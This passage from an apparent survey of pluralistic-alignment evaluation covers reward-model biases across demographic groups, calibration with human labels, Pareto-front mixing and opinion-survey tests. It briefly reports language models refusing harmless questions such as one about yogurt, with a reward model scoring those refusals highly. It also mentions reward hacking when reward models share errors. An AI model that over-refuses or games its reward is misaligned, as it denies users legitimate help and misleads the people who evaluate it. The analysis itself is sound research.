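Re-scoring also exposed a fault in one of the original reward models. When harmlessness has most of the weight, the models trained on HH-RLHF refuse questions that carry no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model gives these refusals positive scores, and the held-out one gives them negative scores. The signs alone mean little because such scores have no natural zero, but the shape of the fronts is better evidence. In the half of each front where harmlessness has more weight, increasing that weight further lowers the held-out scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness. The original harmlessness model had probably learned from harmful questions to score refusals highly, and did the same for harmless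 questions. This affected every method, and without the held-out model all those refusals would have counted as successes.

Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison. They describe its prompts as genuinely harmful, so refusal is correct and the two harmlessness models should agree. But the question about hunting for fun also comes from BeaverTails, and people may well disagree about whether refusing it is correct. A dataset on which the two models agree makes it easier to rank methods, but it may leave out the questions on which people's ideas of harm differ.

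### Reward models compared with survey answers

Common sense is enough to settle the yogurt case. On disputed questions, the result depends on whose judgement a reward model reproduces. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with seven openly available reward models and two sources of human answers. One was OpinionQA, which has 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. The other was PRISM, in which people from many countries rated answers from language models. The procedure has three steps:

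1. Give the reward model a question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, and record the score. Repeat this for every choice.
2. Convert the scores into shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.
3. Measure the distance between these shares and a group's actual shares, divide it by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. The average over all questions is the alignment, and 1 is a perfect match.

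When the choices form a scale, the distance is the number of steps the answers would have to move. If everyone in a group chose the first of five options and the reward model put all its weight on the second, the alignment for that question would be 0.75.

Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for the larger of the two Pythia reward models. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores. Doubling the three scores in the example raises the largest share from 67% to 87% without changing the order of the choices.

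The order of the groups is more informative. On OpinionQA, the reward models tended to agree on which groups they matched well or badly. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), much lower for ethnicity (0.30), and near zero for US citizenship (0.05). Southerners and people with less formal education were among the best-matched groups, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst-matched. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66.

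When different reward models rank groups in the same order, this suggests that the models share a bias, but the measure itself could produce some of the agreement. If a reward model's scores are close together, the second step gives every choice nearly the same share, which will most closely match the answers of the most evenly divided groups. Those groups would then seem well represented whatever they believe.

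Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding text before each question. The text was either a first-person description of a group member, an instruction to answer as one, or a survey question about the group's defining attribute with the answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but very small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and the reward models mostly matched the target groups better without the added text. An evaluator who wants a reward model to represent a group such as older Americans can't rely on naming the group in the prompt.

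The seven reward models also differed in how they scored non-answers. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which one option is always some form of "unknown", Beaver never gave that option its highest score, while the smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it. A comparison of cautious models could therefore depend heavily on which of these two re-scored them. Elle ran the tests in 2024, mostly with one question format. Survey choices are also much simpler than the long answers reward models usually score.

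### Agreement with nine kinds of demographic group

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's ratings of real answers. PRISM's participants had scored several answers to each of their own prompts. Li and colleagues split these answers into pairs and checked whether each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs on which the model and the participant agreed. For each attribute, such as religion, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates. The table gives the range of gaps across the nine reward models, and the number of participants in PRISM's smallest group for each attribute, leaving out the categories that Li and colleagues excluded from their statistical comparisons.

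| Attribute | Gap in agreement (percentage points) | Participants in smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 43 |

Religion has the widest gaps, but chance may explain a good part of them. Each gap is the highest group's rate minus the lowest's, and small groups easily produce extreme rates. The religious groups include three Sikh and five Hindu participants. Even with 100 independent comparisons, a group's rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, and comparisons by the same person aren't independent. Group size can't be the whole explanation, since education also has a group of three but much smaller gaps. Differences by ethnicity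 were statistically significant for all nine reward models, by religion and by location for eight each, and by gender for only four. The significance test also assumes independent observations, so it overstates the certainty.

Li and colleagues suggest that larger reward models tend to be fairer. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest gap for age (1.0 points) but also the largest gap for religion (16.1 points). Training data also seems to matter, since two reward models that started from the same version of Mistral-7B but were trained on different mixtures of comparisons had gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points for location.

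In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Muslim ones −7.08. Because the answers are a language model's impressions of the groups, a low score may come from a poor imitation as easily as from a slant in the reward model. Real statements from public institutions produced a different regional pattern. Canadian statements scored near the bottom, although the imitated North American answers had scored near the top.

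Their attempted fix for the reward models, FaRM, fine-tunes a reward model to score answers written for different groups equally, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2, the average gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the score on a test of ordinary chat also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8. A smaller gap may not be an improvement for anyone, because it can come from lower agreement with the groups that the reward model used to match well. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet the fairness target perfectly.

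Newer reward models have biases too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by changing only the demographic detail in a prompt and keeping the answer the same. The reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt referred to a white person or a man.

### What agreement between scorers can miss

Re-scoring will not reveal a slant that both reward models share. Let their errors be c + d₁ and c + d₂, where c is the shared part. The difference between their scores is then d₁ − d₂, which does not contain c. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of automatic scorers. Disagreement helps reveal individual scorers' errors, and averaging can cancel them, but a shared error causes no disagreement and remains after averaging. The yogurt refusals came to light because only one of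 the two harmlessness models favoured them. If both had been trained on data from annotators with similar backgrounds, they could agree about every answer and still be wrong about how another group would judge it.

There are good reasons to expect reward models to share errors. Seven of the nine that Li and colleagues tested were trained on either UltraFeedback or a collection from Skywork. The underlying language model matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of data. Two reward models built on Llama may therefore share biases even if they were trained on comparisons from different people.

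Adding more reward models helps only if their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking if the models are unbiased, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may develop correlated errors. In experiments by Berant and colleagues, groups of reward models from separate pre-training runs generalised better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, but some reward hacking remained because all the members had similar errors.

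MAESTRO's re-scoring shows that its lead is not limited to one pair of reward models. Whether any stakeholder group would prefer its answers is still unknown. A more demanding test would use scorers with a different base model and different training comparisons, ideally comparisons made by members of the relevant group.

### Calibrating cheap scores on human judgements

Developers can reply that they need automatic scores because five training runs for each of five methods, tested at 11 weightings, produce 275 sets of answers, and no panel of people could judge them all again whenever someone changes a setting. They can also use a small number of human judgements to correct the automatic scores.

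This correction needs a large set of data with only automatic scores and a smaller calibration set with both automatic scores and human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this setup for language models that act as judges. One approach, prediction-powered inference, takes the automatic average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and automatic scores on the small one. Suppose a scorer predicts that people will accept 72% of a model's answers. On 400 answers that people also judged, it predicted 70%, but they accepted 58%. The corrected estimate is 72 − 12 = 60%. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction has a standard error of 2.5 points.

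In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used such a method to compare five models on 4,961 prompts. Trusted labels cost 16 times as much as automatic scores. With trusted labels for only 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of model pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost. Across all settings, it ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly. Confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

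Claims about groups require calibration labels from members of each group, because errors for different groups can cancel out in a pooled set. Suppose a scorer predicts 70% acceptance for everyone, but the true rate is 75% for four fifths of the people and 50% for the rest. The overall rate is 70%, so a pooled sample shows nothing to correct, although the prediction is 20 points too high for the smaller group.

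Trusted labels also have to cover each model. Landesberg and Narayan use a small sample of them to check the calibration for every new model or setting, and when the check fails, their method gives no estimate of the model's quality. In their experiment, a deliberately adversarial model failed the check. An adjustable model needs this check at several weightings, because its answers change with the weighting. For example, the yogurt refusals appeared only when harmlessness had most of the weight, so labels collected where it had little weight would have missed them.

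The number of judgements needed rises quickly. At 400 for each combination, seven ethnic groups, five methods and three weightings would take 42,000 judgements. The sample would also need enough members of each group, since 400 judgements from three participants would mostly reflect those three people's preferences.

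## Whether a group corresponds to a point on the front

High reward-model scores would matter to real groups if each group's preferences picked out one of the trade-offs on the front. Rame and colleagues give the clearest argument that they do. It is Lemma 1 in their paper, the optimality result mentioned earlier, and it has two conditions:

1. The interpolated models cover the Pareto front, so that some mixture reaches every combination of scores on it.
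2. The user's true reward is a sum of the proxy rewards used in training, weighted by that user's preference weights.

If both conditions hold, there are coefficients λ₁ to λ_N for which the mixed model λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N maximises that user's reward, μ₁R₁ + … + μ_N R_N.

The proof starts with any model θ that maximises the user's reward. If another model dominated θ, its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the choice of θ. So θ is on the front. Because the mixtures cover the front, one of them has the same proxy scores as θ and is worth just as much to the user. (If one of the weights is zero, the dominating model may only tie with θ, and the argument then continues with the dominating model.)

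The lemma is sound, but "optimal" here means the best model the training procedure can produce. The lemma holds even if all of the models it can produce are poor for a group. It also does not provide a way to find the right coefficients.

### Mixtures that miss the front

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how the first condition can fail, using an imaginary model with only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

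r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The expert for the first reward is at (1, 1) and the expert for the second is at (3, −1). Every mixture lies on the straight line between them. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), which is off that line and gives a reward of −2.6. Mixing the experts equally gives (2, 0) and a reward of −3.5. The best mixture puts 5/7 of the weight on the second expert and gives a reward of −2.86. Most of the loss therefore comes from using the user's preference weights as the mixing coefficients, and no mixture can recover the rest.

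Rame and colleagues prove an upper limit on this second kind of loss for quadratic rewards like these. The limit depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. In the example, M is 4, the limit is 0.62 and the actual loss is 0.26. If M is 1, the best mixture is exactly optimal. The limit loosens as the rewards become more different, and they acknowledge that mixing is likely to work less well when rewards are fully opposed. In their captioning experiments, separate training did better than mixing when one of the rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. This is a problem for serving groups, because groups with strongly conflicting wishes most need different models.

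Better training can reduce the problem. In the example, mixing experts trained on 60/40 blends of the two rewards, as Xie and colleagues propose, gives about (2, −0.58), within 0.001 of the best possible reward. The second condition is harder to meet because it concerns people's preferences rather than the training method.

### A quality that the scores leave out

Suppose an evaluator measures helpfulness and harmlessness, but one group mostly wants local knowledge, such as answers that fit the laws and services where its members live. The group gives the three qualities weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Four models are available:

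| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Local knowledge | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |

The group would choose D, but B dominates D on the two measured qualities, so the evaluator discards D. The best remaining models are worth half as much to the group. Asking the group how it weighs helpfulness against harmlessness may lead the evaluator to an even worse choice, because the group weighs them equally, and equal weights select B, the model it values least. The hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 11 with or without D, so the evaluator cannot use it to detect the problem.

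Rame and colleagues accept that weighted sums can't capture every human preference, and suggest adding new and diverse rewards over time. They also found that mixtures of experts trained on two captioning metrics did well on other captioning metrics. But all these metrics are closely related because they compare a caption with captions that people wrote. A helpfulness score may be much less closely related to local knowledge.

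Adding local knowledge as a third objective puts D back on the front, but then none of the four models dominates another. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes this as a general problem. As the number of objectives grows, a large share of the options become non-dominated, and the front no longer narrows the choice. The choice then has to be made using the group's weights.

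People can find it hard to give such weights. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a study of energy planning, reports interviews with stakeholders whose weights differed widely. One stakeholder gave energy diversity a fairly low weight because they considered it insufficient without a diversity of suppliers. A person can therefore give a measure a low weight because they find it inadequate, even if they care about the underlying issue. Another stakeholder, with long experience in the field, declined to weight the environmental objectives because they found it difficult to generalize about the attributes the study had selected.

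### Thresholds and ideal amounts

A weighted sum lets a gain on one quality make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate, but many preferences don't work like this. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that people's conflicting objectives have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious formula for turning them into one number. Their method maximises one objective and sets minimum levels for the others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also sets thresholds for secondary rewards. Weighted sums are still common, as in the work of Lee and colleagues.

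Suppose three models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and a person needs at least 3 on both. Only the (4, 4) model meets this requirement, but no preference weights select it, because one of the other two models always has a weighted sum of at least 5. The (4, 4) model is still on the front. The proof of Lemma 1 needs only the assumption that a higher score never makes the user worse off, so it also covers thresholds if the mixtures reach the whole front. In practice, though, a method that trains only on weighted sums does not optimize for (4, 4), and a user who can adjust only the weights may never find it.

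A deeper problem arises when people have an ideal amount of a quality in mind, because a higher score can then be worse. A reader might like a little humour and dislike a lot. If two models are equally helpful, this reader may prefer the one that scores 5 for humour to the one that scores 9, although the second dominates the first. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) analyses a related design problem in which one actor wants more of a quantity and the other wants less, but both agree on an ideal middle value for a second quantity. When the actor who wants more has the larger weight, the best compromise lies on the front that maximises both quantities. If the actors swap weights, the best compromise moves to a different front, which minimises the first quantity. An evaluator therefore needs to know something about people's preferences before choosing which front to draw.

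### Groups whose members disagree

Lemma 1 is about one user with one reward, but a group may contain people with very different rewards. Suppose the front consists of three models, which score (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) on two objectives. Half of a group cares only about the first objective and the other half only about the second. Under the group's average weights of (0.5, 0.5), the models are worth 5, 6 and 5, so the group gets the (6, 6) model. Each half then gets 6, when it could have had 10 from a different model. Nobody in the group holds the average weights, and the group does not correspond to a point on the front even though each of its members does.

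Averaging the weights makes sense if the whole group has to share one model. A weighted sum is linear in its weights, so the model best for the average weights also gives the highest average satisfaction, provided everyone's satisfaction is on a comparable scale. But an adjustable model doesn't have to be shared. When it is set by group label, every member of this group scores 4 points lower than when each person chooses.

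Averaging can also leave a minority of the group poorly served. If 80% of the members care only about the first objective and the rest only about the second, the models score 8, 6 and 2 under the average weights. The highest-scoring model is (10, 0), which gives the other 20% nothing. Records of individual preferences show that members of real demographic groups disagree, so using a single setting for each group needs a justification beyond the lemma.

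### Making each group's reward an objective

Researchers can also put groups on the axes instead of qualities. They collect comparisons from members of each group, train a reward model on each collection and plot how well every language model satisfies each group. In the local knowledge example, the four models would score 1.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 3.2 on the group's axis, so D would come first without anyone having to name the missing quality.

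The second condition of Lemma 1 then holds automatically for these groups, because each group's reward is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with all the weight on its own. But the lemma becomes almost trivial, since the best model for a group is the expert trained on its reward. Mixtures are still useful for people whose preferences fall between the groups, and for groups that have to share a model.

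Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, take an intermediate approach. They keep the qualities as objectives but give each group its own formula for combining them:

r = (α₁r₁ᵖ + … + α_m r_mᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Each group has its own weights α and its own p. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and at p = −∞ only the worst score counts. With equal weights and p = −1, a model scoring (4, 4) has a value of 4 and a model scoring (10, 0) has a value of 0, so maximising this value can select the middle option, which no weighted sum would select. Xiong and Singh treat a group as satisfied when the model's value to that group reaches a chosen target. Training can then aim to satisfy every group, or to minimise a combined measure of how far the groups are from their targets.

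They still assume that every group would score each quality the same way. A reward model trained on one group's judgements can reflect that group's idea of harm, which is the main advantage of using groups rather than qualities as the objectives.

### Averages that hide unequal coverage

If each group, or party, has several objectives, an evaluator can calculate a hypervolume for each party using only that party's objectives, then average the results. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that the average can conceal a large imbalance between parties. In their test case, two parties judge points on a plane. Party A wants points close to (1, 1) and (3, 3), and party B wants points close to (3, 1) and (5, 3). Each party's best points form a line segment, and the two segments are parallel, so no point is among the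 best for both. The table compares a balanced set of points with one that favours A. Its last column gives the product of the two published hypervolumes.

| Set of points | Hypervolume for A | Hypervolume for B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 15.21 |
| Favours A | 5.42 | 2.06 | 3.74 | 11.17 |

B's hypervolume is 47% lower with the second set, but the average is only 4% lower. The product is 27% lower because, for a given average, unequal values have a smaller product than equal ones.

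Zhao and colleagues build their proposed indicator on such a product, an idea they take from John Nash's theory of bargaining:

Ψ = (C − L₁ − λ₁V₁) × … × (C − L_M − λ_M V_M)

Here Lₘ is the loss for party m, for instance the average distance between the set and that party's own front. Vₘ is a penalty for solutions that require the party to give up too much, λₘ sets the strength of the penalty, and C is a constant that keeps every factor positive. The penalty depends on each solution's concession rate, which is its distance from the party's own best solutions divided by the largest such distance among the other parties' best solutions. A rate of 0 means the party concedes nothing. Each party has a threshold for the rate it will accept, and Vₘ is the sum of the amounts by which solutions in the set exceed that threshold.

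With a strong enough penalty, the indicator rises if one party gains and no party loses, treats the parties symmetrically, favours a more equal division of a fixed total, and falls if an unacceptable solution replaces an acceptable one.

These properties don't settle every comparison. Zhao and colleagues write that C does not affect the relative comparison of sets, but it does in their second test case, where the parties' best segments cross. A set near the crossing has losses of 5.18 and 1.78, and a set that favours B has losses of 5.42 and 0.40. Before any penalty, the set near the crossing ranks higher if C is 6 (3.46 to 3.25) but lower if C is 7 (9.50 to 10.43). The larger C is, the more the product behaves like an average. Choosing C therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing the reference point for an ordinary hypervolume.

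The choice of indicator often changes which algorithm ranks best. Zhao and colleagues compared their indicator with the average distance to the parties' fronts on 23 benchmark problems. One problem was a tie, and on 16 of the other 22, different algorithms ranked best under the two measures. This shows that averaging affects the ranking, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is right, because the new indicator rewards balance by design. The benchmarks are mathematical problems and don't involve language models or human judges.

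The distance-based version requires knowing each party's true front, which nobody knows for a language model. When the true fronts are unknown, Zhao and colleagues divide each party's hypervolume by the highest that any method achieved and multiply the results. On five of six drone flight-planning problems, the same method ranked first by this product and by the sum of the hypervolumes. The product suits reward models because their scales are arbitrary, and doubling one group's scores and reference point doesn't change how methods rank by the product, though it could change how they rank by the average.

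The penalty makes sense when the parties must agree on one solution, such as a single route for a drone, but it fits adjustable models less well. In the divided group above, it could count against (10, 0) and (0, 10), even though each half wants one of them. A setting that users would never choose does them no harm if they can choose another. For an adjustable model, it is more useful to report the best result each group can get from the available settings. The bargaining indicator is better suited to choosing a default that everyone will share.

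### Letting people see the options first

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing stakeholders the feasible trade-offs before they choose one. In the decisions it studies, such as whether to grant a loan, the lender wants profit, the applicants gain or lose from the decision, and a social planner cares how those gains are divided between groups. The stakeholders examine a front of possible policies, with the lender's benefit on one axis and the planner's measure of fairness on the other, and then discuss which policy to adopt.

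Which policies are on the front depends on what the axes measure. Using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found the policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity, which requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. When they replotted these policies by the lender's profit and the division of benefits among applicants, many were no longer on the front. Similarly, language models on a front drawn from reward-model scores might not be on the front if the axes showed people's actual satisfaction.

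How much the lender gave up for fairness also depended heavily on how fairness was defined. When fairness meant doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, policies with separate rules for each group could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum benefit. Removing all inequality between groups left the lender with less than 75%. People who chose a definition in advance would not have known about this difference.

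People could read a language model's answers at several settings and pick the ones they prefer. They wouldn't have to state any weights, and they could respond to qualities that no reward model measures. But the evaluator would have to include models that look dominated. In the local knowledge example, the group can't choose D if the evaluator has already removed it.

Gupta and colleagues tested their framework on two synthetic and three real datasets about lending, hiring and sepsis treatment. They set the benefits and costs themselves and did not ask stakeholders to choose a policy. They acknowledge that these values may be contested or poorly estimated, and recommend involving the people affected.

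### Who supplies the rewards and the weights

A group's reward is as hard to observe as its weights, so researchers have to estimate it from human judgements. Pooling everyone's judgements can hide one group's preferences. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 56.2% of choices in the best-served group but only 41.2% and 40.3% in the other two, both worse than chance. Using a separate reward model for each group raised all three figures to between 63.5% and 73.1%. The study is small and its raters were programmed to disagree, so it shows how pooling can fail a group but not how large the effect is among real people.

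Separate reward models need enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines a method that trains one reward model per group and then maximises the lowest group's reward. The statistical bound on a reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with one sixteenth of the data has a bound about four times as large. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the method served it nearly as well as the majority. A method designed to protect the worst-off group can therefore fail a small group because the reward model for that group is inaccurate.

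Their remedy is to learn a set of shared traits from everyone's data and estimate only the weights on those traits separately for each group. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the earlier method, but it brings back the assumption that a group can be described by a set of weights. The model may also have too little data to learn a trait that only a small minority cares about.

Xiong and Singh suggest learning a group's weights from how often its members mention each objective when they explain their preferences. This takes little effort, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. People may rarely mention safety because most answers are safe, yet still reject any unsafe answer. Interviews can uncover such conditions, but their results depend on who takes part and who chose the list of objectives.

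Somebody must also decide how much weight each group gets when groups share a model or compete for limited resources. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this problem when feedback is limited. It proves that if the groups don't overlap and their minimum requirements can all be met at once, there are positive weights for which at least one of the best allocations meets every requirement. If the allocation rule gives enough priority to the worst-off, it selects the same allocation whatever the positive weights are. People can use the mathematics to find weights that meet a set of requirements, but they have to choose the requirements themselves.

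Wu and Bodhwani argue that in high-stakes settings, such rules may need to be justified by public participation or an institution, and good predictions are not enough. They say the same of safety limits, which can affect groups unequally. In the divided group, for example, requiring a score of at least 3 on the second objective removes (10, 0) from the front. The score for the half that cares about the first objective drops from 10 to 6, while the other half loses nothing.

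## Tests against opinion surveys

Survey organisations have asked large samples of people what they think and recorded who gave each answer, so researchers can compare a language model with a real group without collecting new judgements. These comparisons measure opinion alignment, so they are relevant to distributional pluralism, and to steerable pluralism when researchers tell the model which group to represent. They suit adjustable models well because researchers can ask a model the same questions at every setting and see whether any setting brings it closer to a group.

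### From a survey question to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, the dataset that Elle later used on reward models. The full version has 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on, in the survey's own order. To steer the model, put a description of the group first.
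2. Read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next piece of text. Leave out the "refused" option and rescale the others so that they sum to 1.
3. Work out the share of the group that chose each option, using the survey's weights to correct for kinds of people who are over- or under-represented in the sample.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions and average it over the questions.

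GlobalOpinionQA extends the test to countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the dataset from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey, which tracks beliefs around the world. Researchers have since used it to check reward models built for particular countries. Others take questions directly from the World Values Survey, and some replace the second step by having a model answer many times as different invented respondents and counting the answers.

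### Three measures of distance

Let P(y) be the model's share for answer y and Q(y) the group's share. Three measures are common:

- Total variation, as before, is ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, or the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q). It is ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers.
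- Wasserstein distance also counts how far answers have to move. Moving 20% of the answers by three options costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

Suppose a question has the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and a group's answers split 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. Model A predicts 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%. Model B predicts 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%. Both models underestimate "a great deal" by 20 points, but A adds those points to the next option and B adds them to the opposite end of the scale.

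| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| OpinionQA alignment | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Only Wasserstein distance separates the two models, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose it. The last row converts it into the alignment score that Elle also used, taking 3 as the largest possible distance for four options.

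The order of answer options should count only when they form a scale. In a list of news sources, the first option is no closer to the second than to the fourth, so total variation or Jensen-Shannon is the better choice. Many questions fall between these two cases. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, describe only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets as clearly ordered, so for the rest the Wasserstein score depends on spacing that the researchers imposed. Durmus and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon distance throughout, which ignores order even when the options form a scale, so "agree" is treated as no more similar to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree".

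A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model's split 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one in ten people in the group would choose.

### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups in the dataset were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

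Training on human feedback made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, while the older ada, which had no such training, scored 0.798 and 0.811. The newer model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, as it did for approval of Joe Biden, so it gave the most common view among liberals or moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Every model poorly matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

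The researchers then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three kinds of prompt and, for each question, counted only the one that brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This makes steering look more effective than it would be in practice, since nobody using a model would know which prompt to pick. Even so, the gains were modest, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

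Ada had the highest alignment of the nine models with every ideological and income group for which Santurkar and colleagues print scores, yet it was the only model that group prompts generally failed to improve. These scores can mislead because, as with Elle's reward models, evenly spread probabilities can match a divided group without reflecting anything the model has learned about it.

Durmus and colleagues found that, by default, one of Anthropic's models gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's overall, but some of the new answers reflected stereotypes. For example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default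 and 73.9% of the time when answering as a Russian, so for this answer the prompt replaced a 30-point underestimate with a 43-point overestimate.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model's answer was that the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, a view shared by 57% of Turkish respondents. When they asked the question in Turkish, its answer favored free speech.

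### Errors that cancel out

A model can predict a population's average correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still predicts the correct average of 50%.

For the whole population, the human share for A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and the model's share is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the total variation is zero. Within the first group, the total variation is ½(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, and it is the same within the second.

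The errors cancel exactly only because the groups are equal in size, but most of the error also cancels when they are unequal. If the first group makes up 60% of the population, the human share for A is 0.56 and the model's is 0.44. The overall error is then 0.12, a fifth of the error for each group. A study that claims to represent groups therefore has to report each group's distance separately.

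Matching each question separately can also miss how opinions go together. Suppose half of a group supports both a carbon tax and a ban on petrol cars, and the other half opposes both. A model can match both 50% shares with invented respondents who each support one policy and oppose the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore compares the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey, for models adapted to ten demographic groups, none of which includes anyone under 30.

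### Countries that are too alike or too different

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model preserves the differences between groups, which group-by-group distances do not show. For each question, they average the answer distributions of all the countries, then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and that average. The mean over countries and questions measures how much the countries differ. They divide the model's mean by the human one. A result below 100% means that the model makes countries too similar, and a result above 100% means that it exaggerates their differences.

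The test covered six World Values Survey questions and six countries: Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. Four models each answered as 300 invented people per country, with three kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt gave only the country where the person was born and lives. The second expanded a one-line persona into a profile, and the third listed many personal details, such as beliefs and lifestyle. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models.

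| Prompt | Average divergence from each country's real answers | Differences between countries, compared with the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expanded persona | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed persona | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed persona is clearly the best by the usual measure, but across the four models it kept only 14% to 28% of the real differences between countries. The country-only prompt inflated those differences to between 184% and 461% of their real size.

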